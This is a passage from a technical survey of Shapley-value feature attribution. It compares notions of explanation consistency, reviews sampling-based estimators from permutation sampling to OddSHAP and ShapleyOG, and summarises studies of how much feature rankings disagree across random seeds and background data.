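Removal consistency is a weaker requirement than the objection implies, which partly answers it. It covers only the masked versions of one input, so another applicant's form can have a different explanation. It also covers only features that the input contains. Zhang and colleagues set aside a harder requirement, universal consistency, under which an explanation of "I am happy" could include the fact that the sentence lacks the word "very" and so doesn't express extreme happiness.

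Removal consistency also requires one function, but that function need not be a list of fixed scores. The rule "Six points for any proof of income, and six more if the form is complete" gives the right output for all eight versions of the loan form, and it gives the income figures more weight when the declaration is present. So the objection is to summarizing a nonlinear model with one number per feature. An exact rule for a large network is unlikely to be this short, though.

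Zhang and colleagues also concede that most applications don't need exact consistency. They measure inconsistency by the logarithm of the number of different explanations in use, which is 0 for a single explanation and close to n when almost every masked input has its own. They allow a few explanations, each covering a group of similar masked inputs, to reduce the interpretation error, which is the average gap between the explanation's predictions and the model's outputs. The count doesn't measure how much the explanations differ, so one version of their method also penalizes differences between them.

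The level of consistency a reader needs depends on how they will use the scores. The doctor uses the weights to predict what would happen without a test result, so she needs them to be accurate when a feature is missing. An applicant who wants to know how 12 points break down needs only an explanation of the complete form, as long as nobody invites her to work out how many points she would lose if a declaration were missing.

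### Changing the input, the model or the method

Robustness concerns similar inputs instead of masked ones, and requires that a small change to the input cause only a small change in the scores. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls this "continuity", and Sarpong and Commey list a strict version as "Lipschitz stability", which requires the change in the scores to be at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives such limits for changes to the input and to the model. A robust method can still fail removal consistency, because blacking out part of a picture may be a large change to the input, which permits a large change in the scores.

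Lundberg and Lee's consistency axiom compares two models on one input. If a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in the new model as it did in the old one, its score must not fall. The rescaled Banzhaf scores from the previous section violate this axiom. Suppose the lender changes the loan model to give ten extra points for a signed declaration, whatever else is on the form. The salary figure, A, adds the same amount to every coalition as before, but its rescaled score falls from 5.14 to 4.83. Its Shapley value stays at 5. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* reports that the attribution methods then in use for decision-tree models also violated the axiom, and recommends SHAP values for that reason. The axiom does not limit how scores change when features are removed, so Shapley values can satisfy it and still fail Zhang and colleagues' test.

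Retraining with a new random seed produces a new model, which raises a different question: whether the two models' explanations should agree. Suppose a retrained loan model ignores the tax figure, and gives six points for the salary and six more if a declaration accompanies it. Like the original, it gives the complete form 12 points, but its Shapley values are (9, 0, 3) instead of (5, 5, 2). Both explanations are correct. *Unifying VXAI* does not require agreement here, because models can reach the same prediction by entirely different reasoning. A weaker requirement, called implementation invariance, is that two models with the same outputs on all inputs should have the same explanation. Exact removal-based scores meet this requirement if the value function is the same, because they depend only on outputs. The requirement does not apply to the two loan models, since they give different outputs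 for a form with only a tax figure.

An analyst who reruns a whole pipeline may get both a new model and a new random sample. Hwang and colleagues isolate each effect by using separate seeds for training and explanation and changing one at a time.

Different methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If removal sets both features to 0, the Shapley values are ½ and ½. If removal sets the second feature to 0 but leaves the first at 1, the values are 0 and 1, because removing the first feature no longer changes the output. Methods can also agree only because they share a mistake. On the handwritten digits described earlier, occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values would all give black pixels zero if they filled removed pixels with black.

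An explainer can pass most of these tests while ignoring the model. For example, one could return (4, 4, 4) for every form and every model. Its scores would be the same on every run, identical for similar forms, and unchanged by retraining, and its predictions would follow the same rule whichever features are missing. It would also satisfy the SHAP axiom, since its scores never change and so can't fall. On the complete loan form, its scores happen to add up to 12. It would fail convergence, because more model calls would not bring its scores closer to (5, 5, 2).

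| Meaning of "consistent" | What varies | What stays fixed | Requirement | Do exact Shapley values meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run stability | The explainer's random seed | Model, input, method, number of model calls | Same scores or ranking | Yes, with a deterministic model and a constant filling |
| Convergence | The number of model calls | Model, input, value function | Estimates approach the true scores | They are the target; KernelSHAP converges to them |
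| Removal consistency | Which features are left in place | Model, original input, method | One explanation stays in force | Generally not |
| Robustness | The input, slightly | Model, method | Scores change only slightly | Depends on how smoothly the model responds |
| The SHAP axiom | The model, so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition | Input, method | That feature's score does not fall | Yes |
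| Agreement between retrained models | The training seed | Training data, input, method | Similar scores | Only if the models respond alike to masked inputs |
| Agreement between methods | The explanation method | Model, input | Similar scores | Depends on the other method |

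## Estimating Shapley values from few model calls

Even with 20 features, computing exact Shapley values takes more than a million model calls, and few analysts can run more than several thousand. An estimator's designer has to choose which coalitions to try and how to turn the model's outputs into scores. Model calls usually take most of the time, so researchers compare estimators mainly by their error after a fixed number of calls.

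### Sampling orders of arrival

The oldest method, permutation sampling, estimates a feature's Shapley value by averaging the change in output when that feature is added, over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace the idea to 1960, when Mann and Shapley used random sampling to study voting power in the US electoral college. One order of n features takes n + 1 model calls, because the output after adding one feature is also the output before adding the next. The blank and complete inputs are the same in every order, so an analyst who stores their outputs needs only n − 1 new calls for each further order.

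The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is the exact Shapley value, however few orders each run uses. A single run can still be far off. In the loan model, C scores 6 in two of the six possible orders and 0 in the other four, so its score from a single order has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. The standard deviation is 2.8, which is larger than the mean. In one of the six orders (B, A, C), C scores higher than A.

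Averaging m independent orders divides the variance by m and the typical error by the square root of m. For a single order, the gap between A's score and C's has a mean of 3 and a variance of 21. Averaging ten orders reduces the standard deviation to about 1.45, so the mean gap is roughly two standard deviations above zero. C still ranks above A in about 2 percent of runs, and they tie in another 2 percent.

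How many orders are enough depends on the question. Ten are usually enough to show that A matters more than C. Getting C's score to within 0.2 at two standard deviations takes 800. No number of orders will settle whether A or B matters more, because their true scores are equal and only sampling noise separates them. (Nobody would sample a model with three features, since eight calls give the exact answer, but the same arithmetic applies to larger inputs.)

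The orders can be chosen to differ from each other as much as possible instead of being drawn independently. Mitchell and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. One of them, kernel herding, draws a random batch of candidate orders and keeps the one least like those already chosen. Under certain conditions, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. The extra arithmetic grows with the square of the number of orders, because each new order is compared with all the earlier ones, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile when each model call takes a lot of compute.

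### Solving for all the scores at once

KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders. It first runs the model on the blank and complete inputs. It then draws coalitions at random, where a coalition with s of the n features has a probability proportional to

1 / ( s · (n − s) · C(n, s) )

and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Finally, it fits a linear function to the sampled outputs, as LIME does, with v(∅) as the starting value and scores that must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weights from the Shapley regression are already in the drawing probabilities, so every draw counts equally in the fit. With 20 features, about 30 percent of the draws either keep a single feature or remove a single feature, and only 3 percent keep exactly ten.

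Each output helps determine every score. Suppose the coalitions drawn for the loan model are {A} and {A, B}, and the model outputs 6 for both. To match the first output, A must score 6. To match the second, A and B must total 6, so B scores 0, and C must then score 6 to bring the total to 12. Permutation sampling gives the same scores, (6, 0, 6), for the order A, B, C. Adding more coalitions creates requirements that no set of scores can fully meet, so the fit only approximates them. Fitting all six partial coalitions gives the exact Shapley values, (5, 5, 2).

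Some samples don't determine a unique set of scores. If the draws are {A} and {B, C}, both imply that A scores 6, but the other 6 points could be split between B and C in any way. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, use this to address whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, which Covert and Lee had left open. At any sample size there is some chance that the fit has no unique solution, so the average KernelSHAP estimate isn't well defined.

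Any bias in KernelSHAP hardly matters in practice. Covert and Lee built a provably unbiased version by replacing one sampled part of the calculation with its exact value. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census data set. The original had almost no bias and much less variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend the original.

Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that KernelSHAP's error approaches a normal distribution whose variance falls in proportion to 1/m, and they derive a formula for that variance. Every term in the formula can be estimated from the same sample, so a single run can also produce error bars. They tested the formula on a synthetic function of four features, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each sample size. It matched the observed spread even at the smallest size, 256 draws. The test was easy, though, because four features have only 14 partial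 coalitions, and each was drawn many times. With 20 features, 2,000 draws would cover only a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

A simple change improves both methods. Whenever KernelSHAP draws a coalition, paired sampling also tries its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In permutation sampling, the equivalent is to follow each order with its reverse. For the loan model there are three such pairs:

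| Order and its reverse | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Averaging C's score over a pair, meaning an order and its reverse, gives a variance of 2, compared with 4 for two independent orders that take nearly the same number of calls. The variance is lower because C scores 6 when it arrives last and 0 when it arrives first, and reversing the order swaps the two. In general, the variance of a pair's average is half the single-order variance multiplied by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a feature's scores in an order and in its reverse. For C, ρ is −0.5. With three pairs, or six orders, the gap between A and C is now two standard deviations, and no pair ranks C above A.

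Without the six-point bonus, any one of these pairs gives the exact answer, (3, 3, 0). Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse are always enough when the value function contains no interactions among three or more features. This takes 2n calls for n features, or 40 for a sentence of 20 words. Paired KernelSHAP is also exact under this condition, as long as the sample determines a unique fit. With the bonus, which depends on three features together, no single pair is exact. Each pair splits the bonus between the first and last features in the order and gives the middle one nothing, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature two points.

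Covert and Lee introduced pairing for KernelSHAP and proved that it reduces the error of their unbiased version if the value function meets a certain condition. The underlying reason became clear only later. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split any value function into two parts:

v_odd(S) = ( v(S) − v(N∖S) ) / 2

v_even(S) = ( v(S) + v(N∖S) ) / 2

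They prove that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The proof is short. In the Shapley formula, the output of a coalition that contains feature i carries a plus sign, and the output of a coalition without it carries a minus sign. A coalition and its complement always fall on opposite sides, and their weights turn out to be the same size. The formula therefore simplifies to

φ_i = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] · ( v(S) − v(N∖S) )

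where the sum runs over the coalitions that contain i. The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, so it cancels.

For the loan model, this leaves four differences: 12 between the complete and blank forms, 6 between {A, B} and {C}, and 0 for each of the other two pairs. C's value is a third of 12 minus a third of 6, which is 2. If the lender added 100 points to the outputs for both {A} and {B, C}, every Shapley value would stay the same, but an unpaired sample that included only one of those coalitions would give badly distorted scores. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the regression separates with paired samples into one fit for the odd part and another for the even part, so the even part can't affect the scores.

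Pairing can also make the estimates worse. Suppose a model outputs 6 when at least two of its three features are present and 0 otherwise. Only the second feature added changes the output, and it is still second when the order is reversed, so the reverse order gives the same scores. Apart from a constant, this model has no even part to remove, so pairing only halves the number of independent orders. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that pairing is therefore not guaranteed to help, although it did better than unpaired sampling on all the data sets they tested.

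### Giving every coalition size the same share

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a reasonable guess, because they favour the coalitions with the largest weights in the regression. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead use leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much a regression depends on each data point. Calculating these scores for 2^n coalitions would normally be infeasible, but they found that a coalition of size s has a leverage score of exactly 1 / C(n, s). This makes it easy to sample coalitions by choosing a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then choosing a random coalition of that size.

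With 20 features, each coalition size now gets about 5 percent of the draws, so coalitions with one feature present or one missing make up about 11 percent of draws instead of 30 percent. The regression reweights the draws to correct for this change. The full method, LeverageSHAP, also draws coalitions in pairs and never draws the same one twice.

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the whole list of scores is at most εγ times the squared size of the true list, if the number of calls is of the order of

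n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

For fixed ε and δ, the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The factor γ measures how much the best linear fit misses relative to how much it captures. It is 0 for a linear model and 2 for the loan model. Strong interactions make γ larger, so a model that has them needs more calls for the same accuracy. KernelSHAP had no comparable finite-sample guarantee at the time, though Musco and Witter note that later work supplied one.

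Their experiments suggest that pairing matters more than the new probabilities. They compared three estimators on eight data sets, with ten model calls per feature. On the hardest data set, about crime in US communities, plain KernelSHAP's typical error was 34 percent of the overall size of the scores. The error was 15 percent for the version in the SHAP software library, which already uses pairing and avoids repeats, and 12 percent for LeverageSHAP. In separate tests, pairing alone cut LeverageSHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. Avoiding repeats helped mainly with few features, where the sample covers a large share of all coalitions.

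### Correcting a stand-in model

KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP both fit a linear function to the model's outputs, and γ measures the error of that fit. A more flexible function could fit more closely. The method in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) can use any function whose Shapley values are easy to compute, including large collections of decision trees.

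RegressionMSR first runs the model on a random sample of coalitions and trains a stand-in function f to predict v, the model's output for each coalition. It then computes the Shapley values of f exactly. Because Shapley values are linear, the values for v equal those for f plus those for the difference v − f. The method estimates the values for v − f from the sampled differences and adds them to the exact values for f.

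The correction comes from an older estimator called maximum sample reuse. It averages the raw outputs, with a plus sign for coalitions that contain the feature and a minus sign for the others. Every model call counts towards every feature's score, but the noise depends on the size of the outputs. If the lender added 1,000 points to every form, the Shapley values would stay the same, but the estimates would become far noisier. Subtracting f first removes whatever f has learned, including the 1,000 points, so only f's errors are left to sample.

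A function tends to fit its own training data too well, so checking it against the same coalitions would understate its errors. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, train ten functions that each leave out one part, and correct each function with the part it didn't see, which makes the estimate unbiased. Training one function on the whole sample is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster when the functions are trees, but the error is typically 1.8 times larger. If the function is linear and the method reuses the training sample, the correction for Shapley values is exactly zero, and the result is LeverageSHAP.

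On eight data sets with 40 calls per feature, LeverageSHAP's average squared error was 3.4 times that of the tree version, KernelSHAP's was 6.5 times and permutation sampling's was 11 times. Taking square roots makes these ratios smaller, reducing the last to about 3.3. Witter and colleagues report that their method does worse than KernelSHAP with very few calls, when the trees have too little data to learn from. Their larger tests explained random forests, which allow an exact answer for comparison. This choice also suited the tree version, because random forests are themselves collections of trees.

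*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that the errors of most of these estimators closely follow the same formula. The error depends on how the method samples coalitions and how closely a stand-in function matches the model. RegressionMSR has an explicit stand-in, while KernelSHAP implicitly uses its fitted linear function. In Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP, the stand-in is zero everywhere, which explains why its scores vary so much more. The paper's estimator, EASE, makes some of its model calls on a pilot sample, then uses the results to choose both a stand-in and the probabilities for the remaining draws. The paper reports that EASE has lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of calls.

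### Fitting only the odd part

OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues built on their proof, adds interactions to the regression but leaves out those that can't affect the scores. It represents the value function as a sum of terms, one for each group of features T. Each term equals +1 if the coalition contains an even number of the features in T and −1 if it contains an odd number. When T has an odd number of features, swapping a coalition for its complement flips the sign, so the term belongs to the odd part. The method drops terms for two or four features because they belong to the even part.

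There are still 1,140 groups of three among 20 features, and 161,700 among 100. OddSHAP finds the important groups by training a tree model on the sampled outputs and selecting its largest odd terms, a step taken from ProxySPEX. It then fits a regression with one term for each feature and one for each selected group, and computes the Shapley values of the fitted function. The regression has about one term for every ten model calls. With fewer than ten calls per feature, OddSHAP returns the tree model's Shapley values instead.

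Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other estimators on eight tasks, explaining 30 predictions in each with about 100 model calls per feature. The table gives mean squared errors for four of the tasks, in units of 0.00001, and each method's average rank over all eight, where 1 is best.

| Estimator | Text network, 14 features | Image network, 16 features | Tumour data, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features | Average rank |
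|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 | 1.50 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 | 2.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 | 3.25 |
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 | 5.62 |

OddSHAP came first on the four tasks with 60 or more features and second on the four smaller ones. RegressionMSR had the lowest error on both neural networks. The other six tasks use tree models built with XGBoost, so the average rank reflects performance on trees more than on networks.

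The difference matters because tree models appear to have simpler interactions. A fixed sampling plan that assumes no interactions among five or more features had even lower error than OddSHAP on the tumour data, but did worse than permutation sampling on both neural networks. The first two columns are therefore more relevant to explaining a neural network. In those columns, OddSHAP and RegressionMSR perform similarly, and both clearly beat LeverageSHAP.

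### Choosing coalitions from earlier results

Except for EASE, the methods described so far fix their sampling probabilities in advance and treat all coalitions of the same size alike. If a model's output depends mostly on three features out of 20, many of the model calls will provide little information. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the outputs from earlier coalitions to choose each new one.

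ShaplEIG uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every untried coalition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The predictions rely on how similar coalitions are to each other. Each feature that is in only one of two coalitions makes them less similar, by an amount the method learns from the outputs. If a feature seems to make no difference, one model call is informative about the coalition both with and without it.

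Shapley values are weighted sums of model outputs, so uncertainty about the outputs translates directly into uncertainty about the Shapley values. At each step, ShaplEIG calculates the expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values for each candidate coalition, and runs the model on the coalition with the largest. It then updates the learned similarities, which makes the method adaptive. If the similarities were fixed, the best sequence of coalitions wouldn't depend on the outputs, and the analyst could plan it in advance.

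On 15 tasks with up to 512 model calls, ShaplEIG had the best accuracy overall, and other methods beat it only over short ranges of call counts. Much of the gain came from the choice of coalitions. The same Gaussian process did worse with coalitions chosen at random or by LeverageSHAP's sampling. Picking the coalition with the most uncertain output was often worse than picking at random, because an uncertain output may have little bearing on the scores.

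A ShaplEIG run of 2,048 calls, however, can take up to 23 hours of computing on top of the calls themselves. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) cuts this extra time by a factor of 233 to 1,634. It models only the odd part of the value function and selects coalitions in complementary pairs, which halves the number of data points the Gaussian process handles. It also relearns the similarities only when the number of calls reaches a power of two. On a crime data set with 101 features, these changes reduced the extra time from 18 hours to less than a minute. Accuracy stayed about the same on average, but the error on individual tasks ranged from about half to one and a half times ShaplEIG's.

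In a benchmark of 15 tasks that included image, text and tabular models, ShapleyOG had the lowest pooled error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 calls. OddSHAP came second and needed up to twice as many calls for the same accuracy. Other estimators did better on a few small tasks, and Rundel and colleagues don't know what those tasks have in common.

### Time spent outside the model

The newer estimators need fewer model calls because they do more arithmetic between calls. In the table, n is the number of features, m is the total number of calls, and t is the number of calls made so far.

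| Estimator | What it samples | Arithmetic beyond the model calls | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Random orders | Grows with m | Unbiased; converges |
| KernelSHAP | Coalitions, mostly very small or very large | Grows with m·n² | Converges |
| LeverageSHAP | Pairs of coalitions, all sizes equally often | Grows with m·n² | Error bound for a finite sample |
| RegressionMSR with trees | Coalitions, favouring very small and very large ones, but less strongly than KernelSHAP | Ten tree models | Unbiased with held-out corrections; converges |
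| OddSHAP | Pairs of coalitions, all sizes equally often | One tree model, then about m³/200 steps | Converges |
| ShaplEIG | One chosen coalition at a time | About t³ + n⁴ steps per call, plus t² for each candidate | Exact once it has tried every coalition |
| ShapleyOG | One chosen pair at a time | As ShaplEIG when it relearns the similarities, with half as many data points; much less in between | As ShaplEIG |

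The guarantees in the last column aren't equally useful. If a method is only guaranteed to be exact after evaluating all 2^n coalitions, that guarantee doesn't bound its error after 2,000, and with all 2^n the analyst could apply the Shapley formula directly. LeverageSHAP's bound covers realistic budgets, but it depends on γ, which the analyst doesn't know beforehand.

OddSHAP's regression takes about 5 billion steps for 10,000 calls and eight times as many for 20,000, because the number of terms grows with the number of calls. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms when the budget is large.

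ShapleyOG's extra arithmetic is worthwhile when model calls are slow. At a hundredth of a second per call, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. At a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG had a lower error than every competitor after the same total time. The comparison used the same time per call for every method, which probably favours ShapleyOG. A graphics processor can run hundreds of masked inputs in one batch if the whole sample is known in advance, but ShapleyOG needs each pair of outputs before it can select the next pair of inputs.

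### Small errors and stable rankings

The OddSHAP benchmark compares estimators by their average rank on mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimated and exact Shapley values. These ranks don't show how reliably each estimator orders the features. Even an estimator with low error can order features differently from run to run if their Shapley values are close together.

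Suppose four features have exact scores of 10, 6, 5.9 and 1. One run overestimates the first by 0.1 and underestimates the last by 0.1, which leaves the ranking correct. Another run underestimates the second by 0.1 and overestimates the third by 0.1, which swaps their ranks. Both runs have a mean squared error of 0.005.

Squared error also combines bias and variance, which affect stability differently. An estimator with a large bias and little variance gives nearly the same wrong scores on every run, so its rankings are stable. An unbiased estimator with the same squared error gives scores that vary around the true values, so its rankings can change from run to run.

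If the error is much smaller than every gap between neighbouring scores, repeated runs will nearly always agree on the order. The OddSHAP benchmark reports errors but not those gaps, so we can't tell from its results how often the error is that small. Long texts are likely to be difficult, because many words have scores close to zero and to each other. This may be why rankings changed with the random seed when Yang and colleagues explained restaurant reviews.

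An analyst who needs a reliable ranking can repeat the estimate with several seeds and compare the resulting rankings. With permutation sampling, one run is often enough, because each sampled permutation gives an estimate of the difference between any two features' Shapley values, and the spread of those estimates shows whether the difference is larger than the noise.

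## How much repeated runs disagree

Several research teams have repeated explanations with new random seeds and compared the feature rankings. Rankings can differ between runs for three reasons. First, KernelSHAP draws random coalitions, and permutation sampling draws random orders. Second, if background data fill in the removed features, each run may use different rows. Third, a language model that samples its words can answer the same masked prompt differently. The source matters because sampling more coalitions does not correct an unlucky choice of background rows.

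### Comparing two rankings

The most common measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / ( n (n² − 1) )

where n is the number of features and d_i is the difference between feature i's ranks in the two runs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

People usually read only the top of a ranking, so researchers also count how many features appear in the top k of both runs. The Jaccard distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 1 minus the fraction of distinct features in the two lists that appear in both. If two top-three lists share two features, they contain four distinct features, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. For top-three lists, the only possible distances are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

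Neither the overlap nor the Jaccard distance registers a change of order within the top k. Rank-biased overlap does, and it gives more weight to higher ranks. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced it for tasks such as comparing the results of two search engines. If A_k is the share of the top k features that two rankings have in common, a version for complete rankings is

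(1 − p) · Σ_k p^(k−1) · A_k + p^n

where k runs from 1 to n, and p sets how quickly the weight falls with rank. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance. Suppose the first run ranks five features A, B, C, D, E, and set p to 0.8:

| Second run | Spearman correlation | Top-three Jaccard distance | Rank-biased distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A, B, D, C, E | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
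| A, B, C, E, D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.03 |

In each comparison, the second run swaps two features with adjacent ranks, so the Spearman correlation is always the same. The rank-biased distance is by far the largest when the top feature changes. The Jaccard distance is nonzero only for the swap that changes which features are in the top three.

Which model's explanations appear most stable can depend on how stability is measured. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across retrained versions of several models. Over the whole ranking, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two decision-tree ensembles. Over the top five features, the tree models were the most stable. Many features had scores near zero in the tree models, and their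 order was mostly noise. That noise lowers the correlation over the whole ranking but would matter little to someone who reads only the top five features.

### Two runs on the same text

Yang and colleagues made an early measurement of this disagreement for text, using two classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model. One labels Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the other classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They explained 500 inputs from each data set with five random seeds and averaged the agreement over all pairs of runs. They replaced every removed token with a padding token, so only the sampled coalitions or orders changed between runs.

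| Method | Reviews: rank correlation | Reviews: shared top-five tokens | Reviews: seconds per input | Sentence pairs: rank correlation | Sentence pairs: shared top-five tokens | Sentence pairs: seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 20 |
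| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 89 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 128 |

With 200 coalitions, two explanations of the same review typically shared only one of their five most important tokens. Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable, and on the reviews even 2,000 coalitions fell just short of that. This number is close to the SHAP library's default of 2,048 model evaluations plus two for each feature. Yang and colleagues used the Captum package, however, and SHAP may do somewhat better than the table suggests because it pairs coalitions with their complements.

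Permutation sampling looks much steadier on the reviews, but it needs about one model call per token for each order, so 25 orders of a 200-token review take about 5,000 calls. Its advantage also depends on the measure. On the reviews, KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions had a lower rank correlation but kept slightly more of the top five and took two-thirds of the time. On the sentence pairs, KernelSHAP matched or beat permutation sampling on both measures and was again faster.

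Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods with each other, and the results suggest that the disagreement comes from noise in each run rather than from the methods settling on different answers. If two methods estimate the same scores with independent errors, the correlation between them should be roughly the geometric mean of their run-to-run correlations. (The rule is exact only for ordinary correlations, and these are rank correlations.) For KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions, this predicts √(0.63 × 0.84) ≈ 0.73 on the reviews and √(0.76 × 0.75) ≈ 0.75 on the sentence pairs, close to the measured 0.70 and 0.74. By the same reasoning, one run with 8,000 coalitions on the reviews should have a correlation of about √0.63 ≈ 0.8 with the exact ranking. This is higher than the 0.63 between two runs because only one of the two rankings contains errors.

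A more recent test gives higher figures. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) applied KernelSHAP to a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Rankings from 128, 256 and 512 coalitions had average correlations of 0.67, 0.79 and 0.84 with a ranking from 1,024. The test covered only ten short inputs, and these correlations overstate how well small runs agree with each other, because a ranking from 1,024 coalitions contains less noise than a second small run would.

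### Longer texts and misleading errors

In both data sets that Yang and colleagues used, the rankings became less stable as the texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. They suggest this is because a single word or short phrase can decide a text's label. An accurate estimate needs coalitions that show the effect of each such phrase, but longer texts contain more phrases, so a sample of fixed size is less likely to cover any one of them.

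The same number of coalitions also has to determine more scores when the text is longer. With 2,000 coalitions, a 20-token text gets 100 per token, while a 200-token text gets only 10. If there are fewer coalitions than tokens, the sample may not determine the scores. Twenty-five coalitions give KernelSHAP 25 equations, and the requirement that the scores add up to the total gives it one more. A text with more than 26 tokens therefore has infinitely many sets of scores that fit these equations, and the software has to pick one.

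This probably explains an odd pattern in the squared errors. On the reviews, the mean squared difference between runs was 0.00 with 25 coalitions, 0.82 with 200, 0.03 with 2,000 and 0.01 with 8,000. The rankings were least stable with 25 coalitions, where the error was lowest. When many sets of scores fit, standard least-squares software returns the set with the smallest scores, so two runs nearly agree because both give scores close to zero. When the number of equations is close to the number of tokens, the fit is barely determined and can greatly magnify small effects. Yang and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but their figures support the earlier point that a low squared error doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

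Even a mean squared difference of 0.01 between runs can be large for a long text. Suppose a review has 100 tokens whose scores add up to 1. The average score is 0.01, but the typical difference between runs is 0.1, ten times as large. A few strongly emotional words might keep their ranks, but the order of the rest would be mostly chance.

### Changing the background rows

For tabular data, the choice of background rows is a second source of noise. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this noise for a neural network that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They used a SHAP routine for neural networks that doesn't sample coalitions, and drew 100 different background samples of each size. The variance of the scores fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. For the patient's age, the summed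 variance was 153 with 100 rows, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The overall ranking of 21 variables was less stable in the middle than at the top and bottom.

Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and explained each prediction five times, with a new sample of 100 background rows each time, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. One method drew the rows at random. Another, called compress then explain, selected 100 real rows that together represent the whole data set as closely as possible. The table shows how often the highest-scoring feature differed between two KernelSHAP runs for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

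| Data set | Features | Predictions explained | Top feature differed, random rows | Top feature differed, compressed rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Give Me Some Credit is a public data set for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. With random rows, the most important feature was not the same in all five runs for 67.7 percent of its borrowers. If a lender told those people the main reason for their score, that reason would depend on which 100 other borrowers the software happened to draw.

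The background rows alone seem to cause this. The data set's ten features form 2^10 = 1,024 coalitions, and the experiment allowed KernelSHAP that many, so it could try every coalition instead of sampling. The model was also fixed, so nothing else could vary. Hwang and colleagues caution that their experiments don't always separate the two kinds of noise, but that problem arises only when there are too many coalitions to try all of them.

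The other data sets support this reading. Diabetes has only 256 coalitions, and disagreement fell to about zero when every run used all 313 training rows. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP tried 1,024, so noise from the choice of coalitions remained. Even with all 790 training rows, between 9 and 13 percent of run pairs for the two neural networks had different top-three features.

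Using more random rows reduces disagreement between runs, but slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49 percent of run pairs with 100 rows and in 19 percent with 1,600. Trying every coalition takes about 102,000 model calls per borrower with 100 rows and about 1.6 million with 1,600. A single run over the 9,000 borrowers with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

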